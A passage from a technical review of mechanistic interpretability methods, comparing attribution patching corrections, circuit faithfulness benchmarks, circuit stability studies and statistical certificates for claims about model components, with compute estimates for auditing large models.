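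The method works because estimates for the same prompt tend to be wrong in the same direction. In about half of cases in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign.

The median works better than the average because a few errors are much larger than the rest. If five sampled errors are −0.003, −0.002, −0.002, −0.001 and 0.4, their median is −0.002 but their average is 0.078. Adding 0.078 to every other estimate would make most of them much less accurate. On the name task in Gemma-2-9B, using the median lowered the error by 17%, compared with only 5% for the average.

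The sample also has to represent the whole layer. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the median error from the neurons with the largest scores, the correction increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task. For Gemma-2-9B on the name task, the error nearly doubled.

Using 64 patches for the sample leaves fewer for the neurons with large scores. The trade-off for a layer of $N$ neurons is

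$$N(\text{error}_{\text{basic}} - \text{error}_{\text{guided}}) = H - E - C$$

where $H$ is the benefit of the best possible common correction, $E$ is the loss from estimating that correction with a small sample, and $C$ is the error that the displaced patches would have removed. In Gemma-2-9B, the sample's median achieved 96% to 97% of the benefit of the best correction. Samples of 32 or 64 neurons captured most of the gain, and samples of 128 added nothing consistent.

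#### Results for larger models

Zhang and colleagues tested three layers in each of three models. The table shows how much GUIDED-AP lowered the average error compared with patching only the neurons with the largest scores for the same running time. The third task, subject-verb agreement, tests whether the model chooses the right verb form.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Share patched | Names | Facts | Agreement |
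|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 1.8% | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 1.5% | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 1.0% | 17% | 18% | 14% |

In Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP had the lower error on at least 96 of 100 prompts in each task. There is less evidence for Qwen3-32B, with 10 prompts for names, 31 for facts and 40 for agreement.

Some of the improvement may come from rounding, because many neurons have effects so small that 32-bit arithmetic distorts them. When Zhang and colleagues compared the same estimates with reference values from a more precise final calculation, the gains in Qwen3-32B fell to between 8% and 14%.

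The gains also shrank as the number of neurons grew. On the agreement task in Qwen3-14B, the error fell by 19% with 1,024 randomly chosen neurons from each layer, but by only 11% with all 17,408. This could be a problem for frontier models, whose layers may be much wider, unless the auditor also increases the number of patches.

For Qwen3-32B, the method took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds per layer on four L40S GPUs. At that speed, covering all 64 layers would take roughly four to seven minutes per prompt. Reaching the same accuracy by patching only the components with the largest scores took 6 to 15 times as long.

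Whether the correction saves time depends on the accuracy required. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues set a target total error of 1% of the total effect. On the name task, GUIDED-AP reached it 7.9 times faster than the basic protocol, which needed 2,416 patches. On the agreement task, the basic protocol needed 32 patches and was about three times faster than GUIDED-AP. On factual recall, GUIDED-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

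#### Lower error without better detection

In Gemma-2-9B, both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. GUIDED-AP's lower average error therefore barely improved the list of important components.

This is expected from the design, because adding the same number to every unpatched estimate improves thousands of small values but barely changes their order. The saturated attention head in the earlier example had an estimated effect of −0.04 and a true effect of −1.76. A shared correction of a few thousandths would leave it just as far down the list. The random sample is also unlikely to reveal a single large error, because 64 patches have only a 0.25% chance of including any particular neuron in a layer of 25,600.

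GUIDED-AP is more useful to an auditor who needs accurate totals, such as the combined effect of a layer's neurons, than to one looking for a hidden component. It also gives no upper bound on the effects of the neurons it doesn't patch.

### Learning from earlier prompts

A second version of GUIDED-AP uses exact patches on some prompts to improve the analysis of later ones. It relies on estimates of a component's effect being wrong in similar ways across prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B and the 784 of Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact measurements across 50 prompts and used them in two ways.

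To choose which heads to patch on a new prompt, the method predicts the size of each head's error from its score and its record on earlier prompts, then patches the heads with the largest predicted errors. For a head with few measurements, it relies more on the pattern across all heads. It does not correct the heads it leaves unpatched.

The second use is to correct a head's average effect over many prompts by adding its average measured error to its average score. This needs no exact patches on the new prompts. The correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. The two uses need different information. For example, if a head's errors are +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average error is zero and there is nothing to correct, but patching it would remove an error of size 1 on every prompt.

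#### When learning pays

The first use produced mixed results. For an analysis of 10,000 prompts with 16 patches on each, Zhang and colleagues compared it with patching the largest scores using the same total compute. It lowered the error on the name task by 12% for Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B. On factual recall, it raised the error by 20% for Qwen3-8B and 18% for Qwen2.5-7B. Ranking by score already caught the largest errors on factual recall, so there was little left to learn. With 128 patches per prompt, the first use lowered the error on Qwen2.5-7B's name task by 12%.

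Where learning helped with 16 patches per prompt, it needed between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to make up for the compute it used at the start. This range includes the version that learns from Hessian-vector products. At 1,000 prompts, patching the largest scores was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons, and learning was significantly better in none. An auditor who has written 500 prompt pairs for a behaviour would do better with the basic protocol.

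On factual recall, the second use lowered the error in the estimated average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B compared with uncorrected scores. Where the correction helped, it needed about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as it used. Estimating the averages directly from the exact measurements gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using those measurements to correct the scores.

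On Qwen2.5-7B's name task, however, the correction increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues think this probably happened because they patched heads on the prompts where the heads' scores were largest, and a head's error on those prompts may differ from its error on others. Random sampling would avoid this bias but use more patches on heads with little effect.

Lower error did not reliably improve detection here either. In one setting on the name task with Qwen3-8B, the Hessian-based version cut the error by 11% but found 97.0% of the ten most important heads, down from 99.2%.

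### Screening before other kinds of search

Screening can also narrow the search for a whole circuit. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) combine edge attribution patching with edge pruning, which trains an adjustable weight for every edge. They first discard the edges with the lowest gradient scores, then train weights for the rest, starting from those scores, until about 6% of the model's edges remain.

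The test used indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small and ran on one H100. Accuracy in the table means agreement with the circuit that researchers had traced by hand.

| Method | Time | Accuracy | Logit difference of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 4 seconds | 0.698 | 3.13 |
| Edge pruning | 2,921 seconds | 0.772 | 3.48 |
| Both combined | 1,579 seconds | 0.759 | 3.42 |

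The hybrid method took 46% less time than edge pruning and was almost as accurate. It also kept four heads that stop the model from repeating the name of the person giving the object. These heads influence the answer by redirecting other heads, and their individual gradient scores are low. Edge attribution patching missed some of them when it reduced the circuit to its final size in one step. The hybrid method kept them because its first stage removed less and left the final selection to the second stage.

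That result supports keeping a long list after screening, but Gu and colleagues tested only one task on one small model and had not tuned the cutoff. Their second stage can't recover an edge that the first removed. It also trains all the weights together instead of measuring each edge's effect, so it doesn't verify individual edges the way exact patching does.

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, measured how much initial screening can lose. They screened attention heads without a backward pass, using two scores. The first combines the size of a head's parameters with how much its activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. The second leaves out the corrupted prompts, because some necessary heads behave the same way on both. They kept every head that either score selected, then searched among these with path patching, which patches the connections between heads.

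Screening removed 56% of the heads on average. In the larger models, GPT-2 large and Qwen2.5-7B, the whole procedure needed 4 to 15 times less computation than path patching without screening. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the shortened list contained only 60% to 79% of the heads that full path patching selected, depending on the task. After the second stage, that share fell to between 40% and 74%.

The missing heads were not necessarily important, since the smaller circuits often performed about as well as those from the full search. A smaller circuit may be enough for an auditor who needs only one that works, but losing a fifth or more of the candidates at the first step is too much if the goal is to list every head that affects a behaviour.

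### Screening robot-control models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* shows what exact patching can add. The researchers studied which layers of GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 respond to the wording of a robot's instructions. They substituted synonyms or more general words, reversed directions, named absent objects, or removed the text entirely. They ran attribution patching on 10,000 moments from recorded tasks, then exact patching on selected layers.

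For π0.5, exact patching overturned part of the first result. When the researchers swapped directions such as "left" and "right", attribution patching predicted the largest positive effects of any change in wording, but exact patching found negative effects. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the attribution patching estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were −0.05 or lower.

If the researchers had patched only the layers with the highest scores for this change, they might have left out these four, whose estimates were so close to zero, and never discovered the error. GR00T N1.7's action module has only 32 layers, so exact patching of every layer on a smaller sample would be safer for components as large as whole layers.

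### How the protocols compare

| Protocol | What it screens | What it checks | What bounds the misses | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Neurons or parts of attention heads at each position | Highest scores, by exact patching | Random subsets of the rest, assuming additivity | Pythia-12B |
| GUIDED-AP, single prompt | Neurons in one layer | A random sample and the highest scores, by exact patching | Nothing | Qwen3-32B |
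| GUIDED-AP, many prompts | Attention heads | Largest predicted errors, by exact patching | Nothing | Qwen3-8B |
| Gu and colleagues | Edges | Surviving edges, by training weights | Nothing | GPT-2 small |
| Andersen and colleagues | Attention heads | Surviving heads, by path patching | Nothing | Qwen2.5-7B |
| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | Layers | Selected layers, by exact patching | Nothing | π0.5, about 3 billion parameters |

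An auditor could add the random-subset check to any of the protocols that measure individual effects, because it doesn't depend on how the first list was made. With GUIDED-AP, for example, the auditor could use the corrected scores to estimate totals and a separate set of runs to bound the effects of the unpatched neurons. Researchers have not yet tested the check on a model larger than Pythia-12B, and nobody knows how well additivity holds when a subset contains millions of components.

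## Tests of whole circuits

Screening and exact patching both measure components one at a time. A circuit is a claim about many components working together, so it can be wrong even if every individual measurement is exact. A faithfulness test checks the whole claim by corrupting everything outside the circuit in the same run.

### Why exact scores can give a poor circuit

Suppose three components determine a score. A and B carry the same information, and either one is enough to add 3.6. C adds 0.4. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one, the score is

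$$m = 3.6\,[1 - (1-a)(1-b)] + 0.4\,c$$

The full model scores 4. Corrupting only A or only B doesn't change the score, because the other still supplies the information, but corrupting both lowers it by 3.6. A ranking by single effects therefore puts C first and leaves A and B tied for last. Better gradients don't help, because the estimates for A and B are already exactly right. The slope for A is $3.6(1-b)$, which is zero while B is clean.

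| Circuit | Score with only the circuit clean | Faithfulness | Score with only the circuit corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| A and C | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| A, B and C | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The faithfulness test shows that C alone is a poor circuit, but it doesn't show that the circuit of A and C leaves out B. An auditor who believed A and C were the whole mechanism would expect the behaviour to disappear if they were removed, but 90% of it would remain. The backup heads in GPT-2 small cause a milder version of this problem.

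Denoising would reveal both A and B but would miss components that work only in combination, and the auditor doesn't know in advance which arrangement the model uses.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods by the circuits they produce. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models identify indirect objects, add and subtract numbers of up to two digits, answer multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and answer school science questions at two levels of difficulty. It pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of answers right.

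Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so MIB tests each method at several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. It then summarises faithfulness $f$ across circuits $\mathcal{C}_k$ containing a share $k$ of the edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that score highly on the task. It can exceed 1, because a circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that lower the score. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit departs from the model in either direction, so 0 is best. CMD suits an auditor better because it also penalises circuits that leave out components that suppress the behaviour.

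Both measures give little information about small circuits, because circuits with less than 10% of the edges determine only a tenth of the result. If a method's circuits failed completely with up to 1% of the edges and were perfect with 2% or more, its CMD would still be about 0.015. In Llama-3.1-8B, 1% is more than 15,000 edges.

The table gives results for the indirect-object task, with each method's compute calculated from the number of passes it needs. EAP is edge attribution patching.

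| Method | Forward-pass equivalents per pair in GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small: CMD | GPT-2 small: CPR | Qwen-2.5-0.5B: CMD | Qwen-2.5-0.5B: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Exact patching of every edge | about 32,500 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 4 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 16 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | about 180 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
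| Uniform gradient sampling | a training run | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

In Qwen, exact patching produced much worse circuits than EAP-IG, despite taking thousands of times as much compute. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

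They also tested a six-layer transformer trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, exact patching scored 0.28 at separating the circuit's edges from the rest. EAP-IG scored 0.71, or 0.81 when blending activations. Sample size probably doesn't fully explain exact patching's low score, because a small sample would normally pull a ranking towards chance, not below it.

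Exact edge patching was too slow for the two larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B, EAP and EAP-IG both had a CMD of 0.01 on the indirect-object task. On the harder science questions, EAP had a CMD of 0.18 and EAP-IG had 0.22. EAP-IG's extra passes helped more with CPR, raising it from 0.85 to 2.08 on the indirect-object task.

### The 2025 shared task

A competition at the BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop used MIB to compare newer methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams in the circuit track.

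Philipp Mondorf and colleagues combined several methods. Their best version averaged the scores from EAP, both forms of EAP-IG, and edge pruning. It had the highest CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, at 2.43, and tied for the highest in Qwen, at 1.88.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they selected edges. They resampled the prompts, discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, and treated the final selection as an optimisation problem. The resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen. On the colour questions, the CMD was 0.07 in Gemma-2-2B but 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG in Llama.

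Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from input to output. Their method's CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, where it did not do much better than a random ranking. A good result on GPT-2 small is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in another model, even one only about four times as large.

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner in the competition and did not compare running times. No submission used RelP or GIM, so the results do not show whether those methods' changes to the backward pass lead to better circuits.

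### How much circuits change

A faithful circuit might have looked quite different if the researcher had chosen other prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this with GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the number of edges in at least one of the circuits.

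When every edge of GPT-2 small was patched exactly on individual prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the edge's average effect. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Circuits extracted with EAP-IG from 100 random resamples of each dataset had an average overlap of 0.56. The overlap was 0.79 for new datasets of the same type and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrase test left out one of the three tasks. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

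Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. On the task of completing a range of years, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the gradient methods on the instruction-trained Llama. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% to 20% of prompts, but their overlap with a central reference circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. Very different circuits therefore matched the full model about equally well.

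Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. This standard is hard for very small circuits to meet, since two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of only 0.75. On the indirect-object task, the instruction-trained Llama's circuits had just 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is weak evidence about larger circuits that pass a faithfulness test.

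Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle found much more stable circuits with EAP-IG in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026). They studied how four models of up to 4 billion parameters choose between a living and a non-living noun, as in "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". The circuits from three samples of 500 prompt pairs had overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0.

It probably helped that Punzo and colleagues used a single sentence template, kept only pairs the model handled correctly by a clear margin, and required at least 85% faithfulness. The circuits contained 1.7% of the edges in Qwen3-4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. They transferred only partly to related tasks, so a circuit that is stable within one template may not explain the behaviour elsewhere.

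### Circuits that serve every task

Some circuits are stable because they contain parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani tested this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks with 1,000 examples each. For every example, they selected the top-scoring 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of the examples.

They measured consistency as the share of an example's selected units that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and compared the loss of accuracy on its own task with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

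| Unit and method | Typical share of an example's units in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of the same neurons appeared from one example to the next. Learned features behaved much like neurons in the one model tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

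Suppose a developer identifies a group of components as the mechanism behind refusals, and corrupting them stops the model from refusing. The auditor should also test the corrupted model on unrelated tasks. If it can no longer add numbers, the components may be necessary for any coherent answer.

### Sources of instability

Variation between prompts comes partly from the model itself. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* compares edge scores in Gemma-2-2B across 64 types of addition problem, grouped by the number of digits in each operand. Problems with the longer number first produced different edge rankings from those with the longer number second. Reversing the order also changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. The model seems to process the two orders differently, so one average circuit would describe neither well.

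More compute would let an auditor measure differences between types of prompt more precisely, but it wouldn't remove them. The auditor can instead report a separate circuit for each type.

Sampling noise shrinks with more prompts. If an edge's standard deviation equals its average, 100 independent prompts reduce the uncertainty in that average to 10%, and 10,000 prompts reduce it to 1%. Edges very close to the cutoff may still move in and out of the circuit.

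The gradient approximation also adds noise. In the tests by Méloux and colleagues, EAP's scores varied roughly twice as much as exact effects relative to their averages, so EAP needs about four times as many prompts for the same relative precision. Scoring four prompt pairs with EAP still takes far less compute than patching every edge exactly on one pair, so using more prompts is the better way to reduce random noise. More prompts don't correct errors that go in the same direction on most prompts, and finding those errors requires some exact patches.

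Checking stability takes little extra compute if the auditor saves the scores for each prompt. The auditor can then resample and average the scores without running the model again. For Llama-3.1-8B's 1.5 million edges and 500 prompts, the saved scores take about 3 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

Compute can't settle which corrupted prompts or averaging rule to use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid one of these choices by ranking components without corrupted prompts. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, works as follows:

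1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts and compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's parameters.
2. Average the gradients over the paraphrases, which reduces the influence of wording.
3. In each attention or MLP block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients.
4. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, and multiply by how closely the block's gradients agree across prompts.

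The researchers tested the method on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. When they patched heads in ranked order, it performed about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, or better. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its top ten heads all belonged to the known 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's. This comparison tests how good the rankings are but not how much they change between samples of prompts.

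The 500 forward and backward passes take about as much compute as 1,500 forward passes, close to the 1,600 that EAP-IG needs for 100 pairs. Memory would be a bigger obstacle in large models. For a 70-billion-parameter model, storing 100 parameter gradients at 16-bit precision would take 14 terabytes unless the software processed a few blocks at a time.

### Searching for the whole circuit together

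Edge pruning and similar methods consider all the edges together and favour small circuits. MIB includes one method of this kind, uniform gradient sampling, which did not beat EAP-IG on CMD for the indirect-object task. On the colour questions in Qwen, its CMD was 0.20, compared with 0.08 for EAP-IG. It also ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU for the larger models, even with one example at a time.

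Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, need no backward passes. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations during ordinary runs and uses sparse linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components:

$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \|X - A^{\top}X\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1$$

Here $X$ contains the recorded activations, and $A$ contains a weight for each possible connection from an earlier component to a later one. The second term pushes most weights to zero, and the remaining connections form the circuit.

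The researchers compared it with EAP and EAP-IG on 17 small transformers with known circuits. They measured error as the average number of edges by which the discovered circuit differed from the known one.

| Method | Error | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 |

CircuitLasso was about three times faster than EAP-IG and nearly as accurate. But 81% of its errors were missing edges, the more serious kind for an auditor. It also relies on correlations. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues found a connection between a feature for hunger or thirst and one for words ending in "-self", which they attribute to biases in the data.

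CircuitLasso was also tested on Gemma-2-9B, where it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method based on interventions. In that experiment, it ranked features in a single layer to remove gender bias from a classifier, so the result doesn't show that it can find a circuit across a 9-billion-parameter model. The number of weights also grows with the square of the number of components.

Joint methods also tend to discard backups. In the three-component example, a circuit of A and C is as faithful as one that also includes B, so the preference for fewer edges removes B. Sparse regression similarly often keeps only one of two inputs that carry the same information. Dropping backups is useful for finding a small explanation, but an auditor looking for every route to a dangerous behaviour needs to know about B.

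### Whole-circuit tests on larger models

The largest model in MIB has 8 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as GLM-5. The stability studies used models with at most 4 billion, and the largest model used in a joint circuit search, CodeLlama-13B, has 13 billion. For most of the tasks, the answer is a single word, number or letter. These results therefore don't show how faithful or stable a circuit for deception or refusal would be in a frontier model.

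Testing a proposed circuit takes far less compute than finding one by exact patching. For Chinchilla, testing nine circuit sizes on 500 pairs of 1,024 tokens takes 4,500 runs, plus 1,000 for the full and fully corrupted models. These 5,500 runs take about 33 minutes of GPU time, not counting the extra arithmetic for separating edges. An auditor can therefore measure faithfulness in the model under audit instead of relying on a method's results in small models.

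The auditor should also corrupt the circuit and leave everything else intact, which takes one more run per pair. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is incomplete, as in the three-component example, but it may be incomplete even if the behaviour disappears. Mueller and colleagues point out that removing only part of a mechanism often reduces performance, and that there is no practical way to measure completeness without already knowing the true circuit.

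## What a fixed number of interventions can establish

A faithfulness test on 500 prompt pairs gives an average score that may differ from the average over all prompts of the same kind. If the auditor tried several circuits and kept the best one, the measured score is probably too high. A certificate deals with both problems. It is a statistical rule that lets the auditor make a claim only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the probability of a false claim below a chosen limit, usually 5%.

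The calculation is simplest for a single circuit chosen in advance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats any score between 0 and 1 as an average over a stated collection of prompts and interventions. To estimate this average to within $\varepsilon$, with error probability $\delta$, it is enough to run

$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

trials. At 95% confidence, this is 738 trials for a margin of 5 percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of 1 point.

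The formula assumes the auditor fixes the number of trials beforehand. An auditor who looks at the result every 100 trials and stops when it seems good enough will make too many false claims. Asiaee gives certificates that remain valid however often the auditor looks. In experiments on a digit classifier and GPT-2 small, a version that adapts to the variance of the results needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials than a simpler version. The auditor can also run extra trials where the circuit seems likely to fail and reweight the results so that they estimate the original average.

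### The minimum cost of a claim

*Same behavior, different mechanism* extends certificates to claims about which sets of components carry a behaviour. Each trial patches a chosen set of attention heads at the last token, replacing their outputs with those from a donor prompt that has a different correct answer. The trial succeeds if the model then prefers the donor's answer. A set suffices if its success rate over all such prompt pairs is above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.9.

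Suppose the auditor wants to show that a set's success rate is above 0.9 and guesses that it is 0.95. The auditor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.95/0.90 after each success and by 0.05/0.10 after each failure. If the true rate is 0.9, the expected multiplier is 1, and the score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore make the claim as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of error.

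If the true rate is 0.95, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.0167 per trial. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so reaching it takes about 180 trials. No certificate that is sure to confirm the claim eventually can need fewer trials on average than

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error probability. $D^*$ is the average evidence per trial against the closest case in which the claim would be false, when the auditor chooses the trials as well as possible. For a single set with success rate $\mu$, it is

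$$D^* = \mu \log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau} \approx \frac{(\mu-\tau)^2}{2\tau(1-\tau)}$$

The approximation holds when the gap between $\mu$ and $\tau$ is small. The number of trials needed then grows as the inverse square of the gap, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. If the gap is half as large, about four times as many trials are needed.

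| True success rate | Gap to a threshold of 0.9 | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.04 | 293 |
| 0.92 | 0.02 | 1,260 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 5,230 |
| 0.905 | 0.005 | 21,200 |

An auditor can run far fewer trials by making a slightly weaker claim. If the true rate is 0.905, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.85 reduces the minimum number of trials from 21,200 to 224.

If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. The researchers built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that give the same outputs with the same probabilities at a chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. This supports Seth and Sankarapu's argument that auditors need internal evidence, at least for mechanisms that leave the tested behaviour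 unchanged.

### One witness or every smaller set

To establish the claim "some set of at most three heads suffices", the auditor needs to find only one such set that works, called a witness. Any search method can be used, including attribution patching, even if its scores are wrong, because the evidence for a set comes only from trials run after the search has proposed it.

The auditor can test several candidate sets by dividing the initial score of 1 among them. In the trials on language models, the first candidate started with a half, the second with a sixth and the third with a twelfth. The third candidate's score must therefore grow 240-fold instead of 20-fold to reach 20 on its own, but this raises the natural logarithm of the required growth only from 3.0 to 5.5. The required growth depends on how early the search proposes a good set, not on the number of possible sets.

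The claim "no smaller set suffices" requires evidence against every smaller set, so the total number of trials grows with the number of sets. Each set usually needs very few trials, because most sets almost never succeed. If a set's true success rate were 0.9 or more, two failures in a row would have at most a 1% probability, so two failures are enough to exclude it. As in the random-subset check, the auditor doesn't need a stricter standard for a longer list, because the auditor accepts the claim only if the trials exclude every set on it.

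### Trials with registered predictions

The researchers tested this approach on seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were identifying the indirect object, recalling a country's capital and answering a multiple-choice question about colours. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, they followed the same main steps:

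1. Measure the effect of every head on 256 prompt pairs and combine the strongest 32 into promising sets. The search on the largest model was smaller.
2. Estimate the success rates of the best sets on up to 4,000 new pairs.
3. Record the claims, the candidate sets and a predicted range for the number of trials.
4. Run the certificate, drawing a new prompt pair for each trial.
5. Check the certified set on 5,000 to 20,000 further pairs.

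Between 32 and 45,329 interventions per claim were enough to certify 220 of the 223 claims tested. All the certified sets exceeded their thresholds in the final check, although for five of them the true rate could plausibly be slightly below the threshold. The three claims that were not certified all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. The sets tested most often for these claims succeeded 98.0% to 98.1% of the time, which was too close to the threshold to certify within the limit of 200,000 interventions.

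The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. The ranges were meant to cover 80%, so they were slightly too wide, but an auditor could still use such predictions to plan a budget. Some predictions were far from the actual number. One claim about the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model took 11,794 interventions instead of the predicted 3,053.

Showing that no single head suffices took 672 to 2,560 interventions per combination at a threshold of 0.9. Showing that no pair suffices took about 110,000 to 330,000, in models with 56,280 to 165,600 pairs. In six combinations, the researchers found a sufficient set and ruled out every smaller one, which established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. For recalling capitals, that size was two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters,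 although all three models answered almost perfectly. In the 7.6-billion-parameter model, the researchers showed that seven heads suffice for the name task and that one does not. They didn't test its 306,936 pairs, so the smallest sufficient set could have from two to seven heads.

The certificates also avoid a common source of false claims. The usual practice is to measure many candidate sets on one batch of prompts and report the best, which favours sets that happened to do well on that batch. To see how often this misleads, the researchers used GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seeds. They calculated the true success rate of every subset of 14 heads over 2,048 prompt pairs. The usual estimate supported claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates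 supported none of the false claims in 3,600 tests.

The researchers used the same method to certify that refusals in five of the instruction-tuned models depend on a single direction in the residual stream.

### A coverage budget for a 70-billion-parameter model

The largest model in these trials had 784 heads. The estimates below extrapolate to a model with Chinchilla's dimensions (70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads) and to prompts of 50 tokens. They assume the same GPU speed as before, a threshold of 0.9, and two interventions for every set the auditor excludes.

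One run takes 17.5 milliseconds of GPU time by the forward-pass formula. A trial for a witness claim needs a donor run and a patched run, so it takes 35 milliseconds. Exclusion trials take less time because every set can use the same two prompt pairs, so the auditor needs only two donor runs in total. If the auditor copies the heads only at the last token, each run can reuse the stored results for earlier tokens. Recomputing the last token takes 0.35 milliseconds per set when the GPU processes many sets in a batch.

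| Claim | Interventions | GPU time, heads copied at every token | GPU time, heads copied at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposed set suffices | 1,000 | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
| No single head suffices | 10,240 | 3 minutes | 4 seconds |
| No pair suffices | 26 million | 5 days | 2.5 hours |
| No set of three suffices | 45 billion | 25 years | 6 months |
| No set of four suffices | 57 trillion | 32,000 years | 630 years |

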